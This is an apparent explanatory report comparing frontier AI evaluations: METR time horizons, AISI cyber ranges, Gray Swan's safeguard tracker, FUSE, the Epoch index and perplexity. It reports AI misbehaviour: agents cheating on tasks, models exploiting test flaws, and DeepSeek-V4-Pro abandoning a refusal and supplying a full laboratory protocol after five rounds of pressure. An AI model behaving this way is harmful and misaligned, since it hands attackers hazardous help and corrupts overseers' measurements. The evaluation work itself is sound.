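METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates.

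Next, METR picks a harness for the model, such as ReAct, Claude Code or Codex. The model then makes six attempts at each task, for about 1,000 runs in all. Software scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. One way to write it is:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>*β*(log₂ *t* − log₂ *h*)</sup>)

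Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical model with a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 2/3 would complete 88% of 15-minute tasks and 12% of 16-hour tasks. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which for this model would be about 28 minutes.

A model with a two-hour horizon may succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the horizon doesn't describe how long a model works. The human times are those of a newcomer to the project, and someone who already knew the code would often be quicker.

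### METR's latest estimates

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimates for three leading models of early 2026: about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.9 for GPT-5.2 and 4.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 estimate is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the specific number literally.

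The interval is so wide because the test was nearly too easy for the model. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, its curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond the data, and a few extra successes can move that point a long way. The long tasks are also the least well measured. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. These weaknesses are why METR warns about estimates above 16 hours.

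Two outside analyses suggest that METR's trend is more reliable than its individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% under every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. These errors matter less when comparing models, because every model's horizon depends on the same human times.

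In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor does not always make it harder for models by the same amount. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model with twice another's horizon is probably more capable, but the ratio doesn't show how much more.

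METR released its next update on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks of about a working week, and that the length of tasks frontier models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. Both figures fit the earlier estimate of twelve hours in February, which would grow to about 45 hours by September at that rate.

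METR also added tasks that depend more on judgment, and models did less well on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon is therefore good evidence that a model can do long programming jobs whose results can be checked, but weaker evidence that it could run a research project.

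### AISI's cyber ranges

AISI spent five months designing and building Zero Energy, its hardest mock company network. Unlike earlier ones, it had no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI tested three models and published the results on 1 December 2026. The times and costs below come from Constantin.

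| Model | Successful runs | Median time to succeed | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

The success rates separate both Astra models from Sol but not from each other. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. By success rate alone, the range was saturated on its first use, but AISI also published time and cost, which are more informative. GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as its predecessor and cost well under half as much.

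AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results. Nobody was defending the network, and a real security team might have noticed an intruder during the 15 hours of a typical successful run. Constantin also mentions a misconfiguration that gave the models a foothold the designers had not intended. Real networks contain such mistakes, but the result is weaker evidence about a network without one.

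AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. This is useful outside evidence, but all three models tested belong to OpenAI, so the test can't show whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic or Google.

AISI has compared rival developers' models on an older range, The Last Ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview also succeeded 3 times. The later version succeeded 6 times, but chance could easily produce that gap. Results on AISI's ranges also depend on the token budget, so these apply only to the budget it chose.

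The two companies' models were also close on AISI's shorter expert-level tasks. gentic.news' *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos in Enterprise Cyber Attack Tests, AISI Finds* (2026) gives 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos. But Mythos was well ahead on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. That is a narrower skill than crossing a company network, so a model can lead on one and tie on the other. Judging which model is "better at hacking" therefore requires several tests run on both models.

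### Safeguards and conduct in Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan covers far more models than AISI does. In early December 2026, its Frontier Hazard Tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Its chemical and biological benchmarks measure how often a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards, succeeds in a single attempt. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

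| Model | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

These figures allow a comparison between OpenAI and Google that neither company's system card provides. They need the same care as pass@k because real attackers can try again, which makes the gap between 2.9% and 6.2% less reassuring than it looks. If attempts were independent, someone attacking Astra's biological safeguards would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts, and someone attacking Neon's would have the same chance in 11. In practice, attempts aren't independent, because attackers who learn what fails will change tactics.

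Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people attack anonymous models for prizes. Among the 24 models in the November round, the share of attempts that broke a model's safeguards ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Competitors can find attacks that a fixed set of prompts would miss.

The tracker gives little information about what a model could do once someone got past its safeguards. A strong model that rarely breaks may still give an attacker expert help when it does, whereas a weak model that breaks easily may only repeat a textbook. Someone who stole a model's weights could also train it not to refuse, which would make the break rate irrelevant. Gray Swan lists chemical, biological, manipulation and loss-of-control risks as catastrophic, but its headline chemical and biological results measure how well safeguards hold, so readers also need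 a capability test.

### Measuring knowledge and safeguards together

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both under one set of rules. They tested 12 commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot on chemistry and biology. The newest included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which were leading models in spring and summer 2026. Developers have since released stronger ones.

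FUSE has three stages, which follow an attacker without specialist knowledge. In the knowledge stage, each model answers 3,773 multiple-choice questions, and the score accounts for each question's difficulty. In the defense stage, an AI agent hiding a harmful goal presses the model through five rounds of conversation in each of 298 scenarios. In the harm stage, the model receives 200 open-ended requests, and when it complies, an AI judge rates how usable its answers are.

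The rankings differed from stage to stage. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 scored highest on knowledge, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8 scored highest on defense, at 99.6 out of 100, compared with 60.2 for DeepSeek-V3. Models that refused more often did not give less usable answers when they did comply. Jin and colleagues therefore report how often a model complies alongside how harmful its answers are, rather than combining the stages into one danger score.

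The multi-round conversations also exposed a weakness that a single question would have missed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a hazardous request in the first round with a 20-character reply, but by the fifth round it had supplied a complete laboratory protocol.

FUSE has serious limits as a measure of danger. Only 304 of its 3,773 knowledge questions concern specific hazards, and the rest are mostly ordinary science. On those 304, DeepSeek-V4-Pro moved ahead of GPT-5.5, but the difference was within the margin of error. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Three human experts gave scores 23.8 points lower than the judge did on defense and 18.4 points lower on harm, although they ranked the models in a broadly similar order. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge only to rank models. They tested no models from Google or xAI.

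### The Epoch Capabilities Index

FUSE adjusts for the difficulty of individual questions. The research group Epoch AI does something similar with whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on one scale even if they haven't all taken the same tests. Its model of a score is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI estimates all three from a large table of published and in-house results. If Model A has taken tests 1 and 2 and Model B has taken tests 2 and 3, they can be compared through test 2, and results from other models that took all three tests make the comparison more reliable.

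Epoch AI scores models on an arbitrary scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model's score is relative to those two. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

As of early August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on the index, Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1. The 90% intervals were about six points wide, too wide to rank these three. Grok 4.5 was much more clearly behind them at 153.9, a gap equal to roughly seven months of progress.

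The index and METR's time horizon don't always agree. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 in the table leaves out successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests.

| Model | ECI, with 90% interval | METR's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 (148.0–152.7) | 4.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 (151.7–155.1) | 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) | 12 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 (154.6–158.4) | About 6 hours |

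GPT-5.4 scores higher than Opus 4.6 on the index, but its time horizon is half as long. The intervals are wide enough that chance could explain the reversal. It could also be real, since the index combines many kinds of benchmark and METR's tasks are mostly software work.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions of the index are harder to compare. Two index scores are on the same scale only if the same models set the units and enough of the same benchmarks link the results. A company that calculates its own index may add private benchmarks, and it also uses scores from its own tests, run with its own harness and budget. Unless both companies publish those inputs, readers couldn't tell which model was ahead from a score of 165 on the Anthropic ECI and 163 on the OpenAI version.

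Each version can still show whether one company's progress is speeding up. METR used the index this way in its November assessment of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. This ratio doesn't depend on the index's units, so OpenAI and Anthropic could compare how much each had accelerated more safely than they could compare scores, as long as each kept its own set of benchmarks steady.

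### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Because such limits need a common scale, their colleague Pachocki suggested perplexity, a much simpler measure.

To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text and records the probability *p* it assigned to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens:

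perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower one. Perplexity can be measured without an agent harness, retries or human graders. It also keeps falling in small steps as models improve, whereas a benchmark score can't rise above 100%. Developers would have to agree on the text and the calculation, but that would be much easier than standardizing a cyber range.

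In Anthropic's reply of 4 December, Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A developer could, for example, train a model on text that closely resembled the test text, lowering its perplexity without making it better at anything else. A developer trying to stay under a limit could instead leave such text out.

Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, whose effects perplexity doesn't capture. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ widely in their ability to break into a network. This objection rules out using perplexity to compare dangerous capabilities, but perplexity could still be used to track how much a company has gained from the first stage of training.

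### What common tests cost in accuracy and coverage

Identical rules can favor some products over others. In FUSE, an empty reply counts as a successful refusal because the user receives nothing harmful. For one endpoint, as many as 78.6% of turns came back empty, probably because a filter outside the model had blocked them. The rule is fair for measuring what a customer can get, but it gives little information about the model behind the filter. Jin and colleagues therefore also published scores that leave out or penalize empty replies.

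METR has moved away from a single harness for a similar reason. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR used to run most models in its own standard harness, with slight changes for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. METR now picks a harness for each model, so part of any gap between the scores of Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex may come from the harness, which an attacker could often use too.

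A bigger problem is that outside testers don't run every test on every model. METR's time-horizon page has included models from Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, but in May 2026 it still had no estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. None of METR's longer evaluation reports is on a Google or xAI model. Gray Swan had 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra but only eight for Gemini 4 Neon, and its chemical and biological benchmarks covered 54 of its 78 models.

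Some of these gaps depend on the developers. AISI could test Zero Energy without safeguards because it had access to versions of OpenAI's models that the public can't use. A company that withholds such access can keep its model out of the comparison, or leave the tester with a version that refuses. Testers can also rely on developers for evidence. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", based mainly on one model-training contest and what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview. As with Opus 5.5, Anthropic could then review and edit the summary. The judgment may well be right, but it is less independent than one based on running the same tasks on public models.

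General rankings also predict specific abilities poorly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own office tasks. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two at the top of its index. Models' performance on dangerous work can be similarly uneven. In FUSE, eight of the 12 models knew more biology than chemistry, and the subject a model knew better didn't predict the subject in which its safeguards were stronger. A high place on the index is a good reason to test a model for dangerous abilities, but it can't replace the tests.

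None of these common tests measures human uplift, even though OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's lower biology thresholds all concern the help a model gives people. To compare uplift across rival models, an outsider would have to run one trial with a group for each model and a control group, and supervise everyone for days or weeks. A trial of five models with 30 people per group would need 180 participants, and developers might replace several of the models before it finished.
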